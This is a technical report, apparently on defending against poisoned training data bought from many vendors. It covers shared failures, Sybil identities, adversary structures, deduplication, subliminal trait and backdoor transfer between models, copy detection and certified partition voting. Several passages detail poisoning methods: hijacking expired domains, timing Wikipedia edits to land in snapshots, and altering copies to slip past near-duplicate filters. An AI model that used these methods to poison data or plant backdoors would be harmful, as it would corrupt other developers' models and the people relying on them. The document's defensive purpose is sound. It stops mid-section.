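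The shared faults were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and debugged. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

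Annotators presumably do this too. If an answer contains a subtle mathematical error, most of the annotators at all 20 vendors may pass it, and the buyer will see perfect agreement. All the vendors also work from the buyer's instructions, so an ambiguity in those instructions can cause the same errors at every vendor, and choosing different vendors would not remove it.

The experiment has limits. It covered one small program, and most of the authors had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper's conclusion was fairly modest anyway: a system of several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, and might need more versions to make up for it. A vote among all 27 programs would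 have been right on every test, since no more than eight ever failed together. (The question has become current again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap.)

### One attacker under many names

The buyer's 20 vendors may also be fewer than 20 parties. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad parties if each can present g identities. If the limit is half of the names and a hostile company can trade under five, then by this formula the buyer is safe only while fewer than about one company in ten is hostile. The actual limit is slightly higher. If three companies out of 20 are hostile and use five names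 each, while the honest ones use one each, the hostile companies hold 15 of the 32 names, still a minority. A fourth hostile company would give them a majority, with 20 of 36.

Douceur was writing about computers on a peer-to-peer network, which know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, he argued, two of them can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. Even this works poorly:

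- A party with ten times the resources of the smallest honest one can pass as ten parties.
- If the tests take place at different times, a single party can reuse the same resources and pass as any number.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of hostile members can vouch for as many fakes as it likes.

All three have equivalents in purchasing. A large vendor could complete the trial projects of several small ones, especially if the buyer runs the trials months apart. A reference from another vendor is weak evidence if the same people own both.

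A buyer can still tell suppliers apart much better than Douceur's computers can, because it signs contracts, pays into bank accounts and can look up who owns a company. These checks depend on outside authorities, and Douceur warns that if nobody keeps track of that dependence, an unrelated change to an authority's procedures can undermine the system. The checks also do little to stop one annotator from working under several accounts.

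### Listing what can fail together

A limit such as "at most nine of 20" treats every group of nine vendors alike. It covers nine unrelated companies going bad, which is very unlikely, but excludes ten that rent the same platform failing together, which may be much more likely. The alternative is to list the sets of vendors that could fail together and assume that all the bad vendors are in one of those sets.

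The idea comes from cryptography and distributed computing. Hirt and Maurer used it in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), which is about how people can compute something together without trusting each other. They called the list an adversary structure. The attacker may choose any one set on the list and corrupt everyone in it.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, applied a similar list to servers that hold copies of the same data, and called it a fail-prone system. An attacker may be able to capture servers together if they are close by or under the same administration, and to break into them together if they run the same hardware and software. The same reasons would apply to data vendors. To read a value, the client asks a group of servers and ignores any answer that comes only from servers within one listed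 set, since all of those servers could be compromised. If the servers that gave an answer don't all fall within one listed set, at least one of them must be honest.

### A filter that uses the list

The same test can replace the count of vendors in Konstantinov and colleagues' filter, in which the buyer trusts a vendor whose data are close to those of at least half the others. The modified rule and the argument for it are new in this report, though the proof closely follows theirs.

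For each vendor, the buyer forms a group of that vendor and all others whose data match its own, meaning the discrepancy is below the threshold. The buyer trusts the vendor only if no listed set contains the whole group.

Suppose that, of five vendors, 1, 2 and 3 share a subcontractor, while 4 and 5 are separate from them and from each other. The sets of vendors that can fail together are {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}, and only one set fails at a time. An attacker takes over the subcontractor and corrupts vendors 1, 2 and 3 in the same way.

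| Vendor | Group of matching vendors | Original rule: matches at least two of the other four | Modified rule: group doesn't fit in a listed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (bad) | {1, 2, 3} | Trusted | Dropped |
| 4 and 5 (honest) | {4, 5} | Dropped | Trusted |

Under the original rule, the buyer would discard all the honest data and train only on poisoned data. The modified rule would instead have it train on data from vendors 4 and 5.

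In general, the modified rule works if no two listed sets cover all the vendors between them. The proof has two parts:

1. **Honest vendors pass.** With high probability, all honest vendors match each other, so each honest vendor's group contains all of them. Suppose some listed set contained that whole group. That set and the set that actually failed would then cover every vendor, which the condition rules out.
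2. **A bad vendor passes only if it resembles an honest one.** If a bad vendor's group contained only bad vendors, it would fit within the listed set that failed, and the buyer would drop it. A bad vendor that passes must therefore match at least one honest vendor.

The rest of Konstantinov and colleagues' proof then goes through. Let s(n) be the largest gap that chance should produce between any candidate's measured error on n honest items and its true error. If k of the N vendors are honest and the rest are a fraction ε, the chosen predictor's error exceeds the best candidate's by at most

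2 × s(km) + 6ε × s(m).

This is their original bound, except that ε may now be more than one half.

But the bound is weaker when most vendors are bad. With 1,000 candidate graders, 10,000 items per vendor and 95% confidence, it is 12.5 percentage points in the five-vendor example, because three bad vendors that stay just inside the threshold can outnumber the two honest ones in the training data. If the bad vendors misbehave badly enough for the buyer to drop them all, only the first term remains, and the bound is 3.4 points. Both figures shrink when each vendor delivers more items.

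The original rule is almost a special case. If the buyer lists every set of nine vendors out of 20, no two sets together cover all 20, and a group is not contained in any listed set only if it has at least ten members.

### Why two sets must not cover everyone

Suppose vendors 4 and 5 use the same payroll company, whose staff can log in to both. The buyer adds {4, 5} to the list. Together, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} cover all five vendors, so no method can guarantee a good result, however much data it has.

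Suppose 10% of answers contain a rounding slip, and vendors 1, 2 and 3 fail all of these answers while 4 and 5 pass them all. This could be because a slip should count as a fail and an attacker controls 4 and 5, or because it should count as a pass and an attacker controls 1, 2 and 3. The list allows both cases, and the buyer receives the same data in each. A grader that marks every slip correctly in one case marks every slip wrong in the other, for an error rate of 10%. Tossing a coin for each slip gives an expected error rate of 5% in both cases.

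The argument works for any two listed sets that together cover all the vendors. If the sets overlap, the vendors in both can support either story. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least for a buyer with no other evidence. In cryptography, Hirt calls the same condition Q2.

Malkhi and Reiter need a stricter condition, that no four listed sets cover all the servers. Their clients can't wait for every server, because they can't tell a slow server from a dead one. The most recent update may not have reached the servers in one set, and the reader may not hear from those in another. A buyer who has every delivery doesn't have this problem, so it is enough that no two listed sets cover all the suppliers.

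### A platform behind twelve vendors

If 12 of the 20 vendors rent the same labelling platform, a successful attack on it would compromise all 12. An attack has a 0.5% chance of success, and each vendor also has a 5% chance of going bad independently. Under the original rule, a successful attack on the platform is enough to defeat the buyer, so the risk is about 1 in 200.

The buyer could list the platform's 12 vendors as one set, but it should allow for more than that. If the platform fails, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other eight vendors is bad too. A better list contains two kinds of set:

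- all 12 platform vendors plus any three others
- any five platform vendors plus any four others

No two of these sets cover all 20 vendors. Under the rule, the buyer trusts a vendor if its group includes at least five of the eight vendors off the platform, or four of them and at least six on it. The platform's vendors therefore affect the result only when the group includes exactly four of the other eight.

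The chance that the bad vendors don't fit within any listed set is about 1 in 58,000. That is much better than 1 in 200 but much worse than 1 in 90 million, because 12 vendors on one platform add little more assurance than one. However, five bad vendors are enough to defeat the new rule if they are all off the platform, whereas the original rule can withstand any nine.

### What the buyer has to know

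To draw up the list, the buyer needs to know what its vendors share. It would have to ask each vendor who owns it, which subcontractors and labelling platforms it uses, what software updates itself automatically, and which outsiders can log in to its systems, then ask the same questions about the subcontractors. Some shared dependencies are several steps away. The break-in at Mercor, for example, began with a security scanner used by the makers of one of its software libraries. A vendor may not know about a dependency that remote.

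The next table shows the effect of omissions. In each row, some of the eight vendors that the buyer believes don't use the platform secretly rent it too.

| Vendors that secretly use the platform | Chance that the bad vendors fit in no listed set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 870 |
| 4 | 1 in 200 |

The list has enough slack to absorb one mistake, or perhaps two. With four, the buyer is back where it started.

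A list with no slack can fail after a single omission. In the five-vendor example, suppose vendor 4 also uses the subcontractor and the buyer doesn't know. When the attacker takes over the subcontractor, vendors 1 to 4 match each other. Their group doesn't fit in any listed set, so the buyer trusts all four. Vendor 5, the only honest one left, matches none of them, so the buyer drops it. The buyer couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because four honest vendors and one bad one would produce the same pattern.

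Listing too much is also a problem, because each vendor added to a set makes it more likely that two sets together cover every vendor. If a buyer lists every conceivable connection, no rule will work. The buyer has to leave out the remote ones, which means judging probabilities after all, if only roughly.

The finished list would also be useful to an attacker, because it shows where one break-in would compromise the most vendors. Malkhi and Reiter designed a version of their system to avoid this danger, in which clients don't need to know the list. The buyer can simply keep the list confidential, and should probably guard it as carefully as the data.

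Sometimes a single failure could compromise all 20 vendors, perhaps because they all use the same cloud provider or chatbot. Comparing vendors can't protect the buyer against that failure, so the buyer will need evidence from outside the group, such as items it has checked itself.

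## When vendors draw on the same upstream data

All 20 vendors can also pass on the same poisoned items if they took them from one public dataset, even when every vendor is honest and nobody has broken into them or any service they use.

Suppose all 20 vendors deliver 10,000 items each, including the same 3,000 from an upstream dataset. Someone has poisoned 30 of those 3,000 by changing fails to passes. Each delivery is then 0.3% poisoned, and the buyer receives 600 poisoned items among 200,000.

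Comparing vendors doesn't reveal the error, because every vendor's pass rate is too high by the same 0.003. The buyer also can't use a list of sets of vendors that might fail together, because one of those sets would contain all 20 vendors.

Shared upstream data also reduces the attacker's work. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. If each upstream item reaches the buyer in 20 copies, the attacker can put 260 poisoned copies into the buyer's data by altering only 13 items, although 20 copies of one item probably teach a model less than 20 different items would.

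### Agreement without independence

Shared items make the pooled pass rate less accurate even if nobody has poisoned them. If the true pass rate is 0.5 and all 200,000 items are independent, the pooled rate will typically be off by about 0.0011. With the shared block, it is typically off by 0.0029, because any chance imbalance among the 3,000 upstream items is repeated 20 times. The buyer's 200,000 items therefore give only about as precise an estimate as 30,000 independent ones.

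The vendors agree more closely than they would if their data were independent. Their pass rates typically differ from the group's average by about 0.0042 instead of 0.005. This closer agreement is a sign of inaccuracy that a buyer could mistake for accuracy. Even a suspicious buyer couldn't tell much from it, because with only 20 vendors the measured spread often comes out 16% too low by chance.

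### Removing duplicates

The obvious remedy is to keep one copy of each identical item, which deletes 57,000 surplus copies and leaves 143,000 items, of which 30 are poisoned. The poisoned share falls from 0.3% to about 0.02%. An attacker who expects deduplication can poison 250 of the 3,000 upstream items instead of 30, and all 250 will remain, but each will appear once instead of 20 times.

Finding the shared block also makes rechecking more effective. If trusted people recheck 500 random items from one vendor, they have a 21% chance of missing all 30 poisoned ones. If they recheck 500 of the 3,000 shared items instead, that chance falls to about 0.4%, and the result applies to every vendor.

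Exact matching misses copies that differ at all, because software usually finds identical items by computing a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one character does. Honest vendors alter upstream material when they correct the spelling, change the layout, translate it or add their own labels. If each vendor makes its own changes, exact matching removes none of the 600 poisoned items.

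Dataset builders therefore also search for near-duplicates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) splits each document into every overlapping run of five characters. It treats two documents as duplicates if the runs they share make up at least about 80% of all the distinct runs in the pair. Changing one character replaces five runs with new ones, so a vendor can bring the similarity down to 80% by changing every 45th character, or about one letter every eight words in English. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) uses runs of 25 characters and a threshold of about 85%, which a vendor could defeat by changing about one letter every 50 words. A translation or a thorough paraphrase escapes both methods.

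A looser threshold would catch more altered copies, but it would also merge items that are only similar, such as different students' answers to the same question.

Choosing which copy to keep creates another risk. Alrashed and Orabona keep whichever copy they process first, and Tokpanov and colleagues keep the one from the dataset they rank highest. Suppose an attacker plants a slightly altered version of a popular document in the top-ranked dataset. The software groups it with the clean versions from the other datasets, deletes the clean versions, and keeps the poisoned one.

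### How much real corpora overlap

The 30% in the example is an assumption. Paid vendors rarely publish what they deliver, but free training corpora are easier to measure, and some overlap by more than 30%. Alrashed and Orabona found that over 40% of the tokens across major Arabic web corpora were duplicated between sources. Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which each team filters in its own way.

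By contrast, when Tokpanov and colleagues combined four English corpora, all derived mostly from Common Crawl, removing duplicates between them cut the total by only about 11%. But two of the four, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, were each about 80% internal duplicates. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens contain only about 1 trillion unique ones.

Datasets don't necessarily overlap much. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, reports possible matches in three other German datasets for only 5% of its web pages and 9% of its PDFs. The comparison was limited because one of the three datasets doesn't list its documents' web addresses, so nobody can check directly whether it took pages from the same places.

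Alrashed and Orabona see the overlap as useful. They argue that a document kept by several teams with different filters is probably a good one, so they built training sets from documents found in at least two corpora. Small models trained on the Arabic version scored 4.5% higher than models trained on the best single corpus. The Hindi version also beat the best single corpus, but did slightly worse than merging all the corpora and removing duplicates.

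This is reasonable evidence about ordinary quality, because the teams did make separate decisions about what to keep. They didn't collect separate evidence about whether a page was genuine, though, and some didn't even start from separate data. CulturaX, one of the corpora, was partly built from a multilingual version of C4, and those two share more Arabic text than any other pair. (Repetition isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Tokpanov and colleagues found that the most frequent duplicate in DCLM was a spam message.)

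In the running example, using the rule to defend against poisoning would raise the poisoned share to 1%. A buyer who kept only items supplied by at least two vendors would keep exactly the 3,000 upstream items and discard 140,000 clean ones.

### Poisoning the source itself

An attacker first has to get bad items into data that many people copy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two cheap ways to do this.

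The first attack works on image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images, often years after its makers looked at them. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any image at the listed addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a test on their own copy, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

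To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. People seldom downloaded the largest datasets whole, because those mainly served as upstream sources for smaller ones. Two of the smaller ones, PMD and LAION-Aesthetics, consisted almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A buyer who found that the two agreed would therefore have learned very little.

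The second attack uses Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many training sets use the full snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if an editor removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot, with figures for other languages ranging from under 1% to about 25%. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia blocking an attacker or limiting how fast one person can edit.

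They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack against two of the image datasets, and found none.

Some of this has since been fixed. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of the original images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Checking also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the rest had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. And a hash only proves that an image hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so an image that was already poisoned by then would pass the check.

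For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors had had time to correct it. Both suggestions also appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), written two years later by the US National Security Agency with other security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies also advise developers to check hashes, remove near-duplicates and keep a signed record of where each item came from and who changed it.

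Two of their other recommendations work less well when vendors share a source. One is to have suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromised material. All 20 vendors in the example could honestly sign that, because none of them knows about the 30 items. The other, which Carlini and colleagues had also raised, is to trust a captioned image from the web only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, unless the sites copy their pictures from one another or from the same photo library.

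The record of origins would help the buyer much more. With it, the buyer could count the upstream dataset as a separate source instead of attributing its items to 20 vendors. There would then be 21 sources, only one of them bad, and the vendors' own items would be independent again, which is close to the situation the theorems describe. The buyer still couldn't expect to identify the bad source by comparison, because only 30 of its 3,000 items (1%) are poisoned, and in a source of that size nearly 2% must be poisoned before comparison beats pooling.

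### A shared model

The upstream source can also be a model. Employers have dismissed contractors for submitting AI-written work, and if workers at all 20 vendors use the same chatbot, the vendors will share its mistakes. Suppose 4% of all answers have a flaw that the chatbot misses, and half of each vendor's annotators rely on the chatbot. Each vendor will then wrongly pass about 2% of the answers it grades, all with the same flaw. Removing duplicates won't remove these errors, because each vendor graded different answers.

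At least a careful checker could spot those mistakes one by one. Some properties of a model may pass into data that contains no visible mistakes at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They first released the work in 2025. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
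2. Have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
3. Filter out anything malformed or connected with the trait.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on what is left.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect.

The researchers then used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining sequences still gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions. The same teacher also wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the correct and harmless-looking ones, but students trained on them gave malicious answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

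They also proved a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one very small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, it can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher and will almost always move somewhat in the same direction.

Sharing an identical starting point seems to matter in practice too. In Cloud and colleagues' tests with numbers, the trait passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share one. Later results are less clear-cut. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student from the same family named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none before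 training. Ordinary language may transmit traits between a wider range of models than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language transmitted a trait between models with different architectures.

The most worrying result for a data buyer is from Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher wrote. The student saw no names or French in training, but it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which a vendor selling finished text wouldn't supply. The team also transferred the backdoor through the text alone, but they used 4.5 million sequences,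 far more than the buyer's 200,000 items.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiments on OpenAI's models don't settle whether LoRA is responsible, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The student models also trained only on one teacher model's output. A vendor would deliver such output mixed with human work, which may well weaken the effect.

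The buyer is most exposed if it fine-tunes the same open model that its vendors use to write answers. It couldn't count on finding the problem by reading the items, since each one may be good, but statistical checks might work better. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on small models that replaced all of a teacher's numbers with random draws, preserving only how often each number came first. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived, so much of the signal lay in those frequencies. A buyer could look for a vendor with unusual frequencies, but vendors that all use the same model will have the same ones.

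### Detecting copying through shared mistakes

Database researchers ran into hidden copying when they tried to combine facts from many websites. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, which is often wrong, and the fifth added an error of its own. A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong because three of the five votes come from the same source.

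Their solution relies on there usually being one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because they are both right. They are much less likely to independently give the same wrong answer, so shared mistakes suggest copying.

The buyer could apply this by giving the same 100 questions to every vendor. Let e be the chance that a vendor working alone gets a question wrong, w the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of its answers that a copying vendor copies. Two vendors' answers to each question determine a factor, which multiplies the odds that the vendors are connected. The last column uses e = 5%, w = 10 and c = 30%.

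| The two vendors give | Factor | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 1 + ce/(1 − e) | 1.02 |
| The same wrong answer | 1 − c + cw/e | 61 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.7 |

Two independent vendors would typically share about 90 right answers and differ on the other ten. Multiplying the factors then cuts the odds of copying to about a ninth of what they were. If one vendor copies from the other, they might share 91 right answers and two wrong ones, and differ on seven. The odds then rise about 1,300 times, nearly all because of the two shared mistakes, and a buyer who began by thinking copying was 1% likely should now be about 93% sure of it.

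Two vendors that took their answers from the same hidden source would share its mistakes, just as if one had copied directly from the other, and Dong and colleagues report that their method stayed accurate in simulations of this kind. A buyer that knows about a connection can give the copied votes less weight. In their scheme, a vendor that copies 30% of its answers from one other vendor gets 0.7 of a vote when the two agree, because there is a 70% chance that it reached the answer independently.

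However, the basic calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes, and annotators may do the same on hard questions. If each question has only one tempting wrong answer, setting w to 1 in the same formula reduces the factor for a shared mistake from 61 to 6.7. Two shared mistakes would then raise a 1% suspicion to only about 13%. Pass-or-fail grading always has this problem because it allows only one wrong answer. The buyer should use open-ended questions, preferably ones that people tend to get wrong in different ways.

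The buyer also has to know which answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues' algorithm can start without an answer key. It estimates the right answers by voting, uses those estimates to detect copying, gives copied votes less weight, and repeats until the results settle. This can work when enough sources are independent. If all 20 vendors repeat the same wrong answer from one upstream source, no vote contradicts it, and the algorithm will label it correct. A buyer who already knows the answers to the 100 questions avoids this problem, but the check uses 2,000 answers, or 1% of what it buys.

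Planted questions are most useful for finding a shared chatbot or a shared answer key. They won't reveal that vendors padded their deliveries with the same public documents, so the buyer has to search for near-duplicates too. A connection between vendors doesn't prove that anyone has poisoned the shared source. The buyer can use it to work out how many separate opinions it has bought and which material its own people should check first.

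## Defences that do not need most vendors to be clean

Bribed annotators, a break-in at a shared platform and a poisoned public dataset can each leave bad items at most of the buyer's vendors. Comparing vendors then doesn't show which items are bad. The buyer can instead compare annotators, limit how much a small group of items can influence the model, or check deliveries against items it already trusts.

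### Comparing annotators instead of vendors

If 20 of the 2,000 annotators are malicious, about 13 of the 20 vendors employ at least one. But if the buyer counts each annotator as a source, ε is 0.01 and the theorems apply again.

Each annotator supplies 100 items, so the error scale ε/√m is 0.01/√100, or 0.001. Pooling could give an error of 0.01 if the malicious annotators poison all their items. But if they poison only 5% of them, pooling limits the error to 0.0005 and is the better choice.

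The next table gives these scales, without constant factors, along with the case of a wholly hostile vendor.

| What is bad | Pooling | Comparing vendors | Comparing annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item from one vendor | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Every item from 20 annotators at 13 vendors | 0.01 | No guarantee | 0.001 |
| 5% of the items from those 20 annotators | 0.0005 | No guarantee | 0.001 |

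The first row shows that comparing annotators, the finer grouping, is ten times worse than comparing vendors when a vendor is bad throughout.

Honest annotators also differ more than honest vendors do. With a true pass rate of 0.5, chance alone gives an annotator's pass rate a standard deviation of 0.05. If differences in leniency add another standard deviation of 0.05, the total is about 0.07, and a malicious annotator can deviate correspondingly further from the average without standing out.

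Grouping data by annotator rather than by vendor works for estimating simple quantities such as pass rates, but not for choosing among many models. With 1,000 candidate graders, the threshold in Konstantinov and colleagues' filter is 0.053 for vendors but about 0.61 for annotators. An annotator who passes everything differs from honest ones by only about 0.4 when the true pass rate is 60%, so the filter would usually keep that annotator.

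### What good records make possible

Comparing annotators requires IDs that each belong to one person, which is hard to guarantee because people buy and sell worker accounts. Customers can also group items by other records, such as timestamps and storage locations. The intruder at Mercor had access for six days in March 2026. A customer with those records could have set aside only the items on the affected systems during those days.

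Baracaldo and co-authors proposed a filter based on records of data origin in 2017. In one version, the buyer groups items by origin, trains a model with and without each group, and drops any group whose removal improves accuracy on trusted test items. This doesn't require most groups to be clean, but it only catches groups that noticeably lower accuracy. One annotator's 100 items are 0.05% of the buyer's data, and removing them would hardly change accuracy on a 500-item test. A backdoor might not lower the measured accuracy at all.

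Records can also show which items are more likely to be bad. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied a learner who knows each item's chance of being corrupted, at least to within a constant factor. For the average of a bounded quantity, they proved that the learner can do about as well as possible by picking a cut-off t and discarding every item with a higher chance than that. If N(t) items remain, the squared error is of order

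1/N(t) + t².

Suppose past audits suggest that 0.1% of items are bad at ten of the vendors and 2% at the other ten. Using all 200,000 items gives an error of order 0.02, while using only the better 100,000 gives about 0.003, so the buyer would do better to discard the other half. Every vendor probably has some bad items, so a whole-source guarantee would not apply. The calculation fails if the audits underestimate a vendor's rate of bad items, which can happen when an attacker behaves well during audits.

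### Training many graders and taking a vote

A buyer who doesn't know where the bad items are can still make sure that each one has little influence. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced a way to do this in *Deep Partition Aggregation*:

1. Compute a hash of each item from its content alone.
2. Use the hash to sort the items into k separate partitions.
3. Train one model on each partition, with no contact between them.
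4. Give every new input to all k models and take the most popular answer.

Each added item goes into only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The vote gap between the top two answers therefore gives a certified lower bound on how many added items it would take to change the result.

Suppose the buyer splits its 200,000 items into 1,000 partitions of about 200 and trains a grader on each. On one bad answer, 800 graders vote to fail and 200 vote to pass. If an attacker switched 300 of the fail votes, the result would be a 500 to 500 tie, which counts as a fail. Each added or removed item affects only one grader, so up to 300 of them can't change the mark. An altered item can affect two graders, because its new content may put it in a different partition, so the certificate covers only 150 alterations.

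The buyer doesn't have to start with clean data. If the delivered data contains up to 300 planted items, the vote still gives the mark it would have given without them. That mark may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the planted items.

Voting also protects against backdoors, because the buyer counts the votes on whatever answer arrives, including one that contains a trigger phrase. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. If 250 planted items each flip one grader's vote, the triggered answer still fails, but by 550–450 instead of 800–200. The gap of 100 certifies the mark against only 50 planted items, so the buyer can see that this decision is less secure than most.

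### Partitions by vendor or by content

The buyer could instead train one grader per vendor. If 17 of the 20 graders fail the answer, seven vendors could supply entirely hostile data without changing the mark. But this guarantee depends on how many vendors have any bad data, so it no longer holds if eight vendors each supply a single bad item.

The table below shows how many graders each attack can reach when the attacker adds poisoned items to the honest ones. It uses the two votes above, 17–3 and 800–200.

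| Poisoned items added | Graders reached, one per vendor (limit 7) | Graders reached, by hash (limit 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at one vendor | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 250 at one vendor | 1 | Up to 250 |
| 250 spread over all vendors | 20 | Up to 250 |
| 30 upstream items that all 20 vendors copy exactly | 20 | Up to 30 |
| The same 30 items, reworded differently by each vendor | 20 | Up to 600 |

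Partitioning data by vendor protects against a few very bad vendors, while partitioning by hash protects against a few bad items from any vendor. Exact copies of an item have the same hash and go into the same partition, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it, but reworded copies have different hashes and can spread across partitions.

A compromise is to assign items to graders by hashing the annotator's ID, so that each annotator's work goes to only one grader. With 100 graders, each trained on the work of about 20 annotators, 20 malicious annotators can affect at most 20 graders however many items they poison, so they cannot reverse a 70 to 30 majority. One hostile vendor with 100 annotators could still affect all 100 graders.

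The buyer could group near-duplicates and send each group to one grader to deal with reworded copies, but this would weaken the guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends the method to data whose items are connected, requires that an item's partition not depend on the value of any other item an attacker could poison. Grouping breaks this condition because an attacker could plant a document that resembles two others, which would merge their groups and move honest items to a different grader. One planted item would then affect several graders, so the certificate would have to shrink. Hashing each item after lowercasing it and removing punctuation and spacing is safer, but it catches only small edits, not paraphrases.

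### The cost in accuracy

More partitions allow larger certificates, up to half the number of partitions, but leave each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column below gives the number of changes that at least half of all test images could withstand while keeping the correct label.

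| Data | Partitions | Accuracy | Certified changes, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

In the MNIST test with 3,000 partitions, each model was trained on about 20 digit images and was right only half the time, yet their combined vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, adding partitions lowered accuracy so much that the certificates shrank.

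Results are far better when the attacker can change only labels, as when a buyer uses vendors only for grading. Every model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images and needs its own partition only for the labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels.

Certificates may not get much better without learners that need fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If a grader needs 400 good examples, the buyer could use 500 partitions and certify against at most 250 poisoned examples.

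That limit leaves room to prove more about each model. The usual certificate assumes that one bad item is enough to capture a grader. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels a model can withstand. If an attacker has to capture eight of 20 graders, and each takes at least five changed labels, the attacker needs at least 40 changes instead of eight. In the paper's experiments, a few partitions with robust models gave stronger guarantees than many partitions. However, the exact method covers only changed labels and sufficiently wide neural networks.

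### Votes among language models

Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, which makes small partitions more practical. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each.

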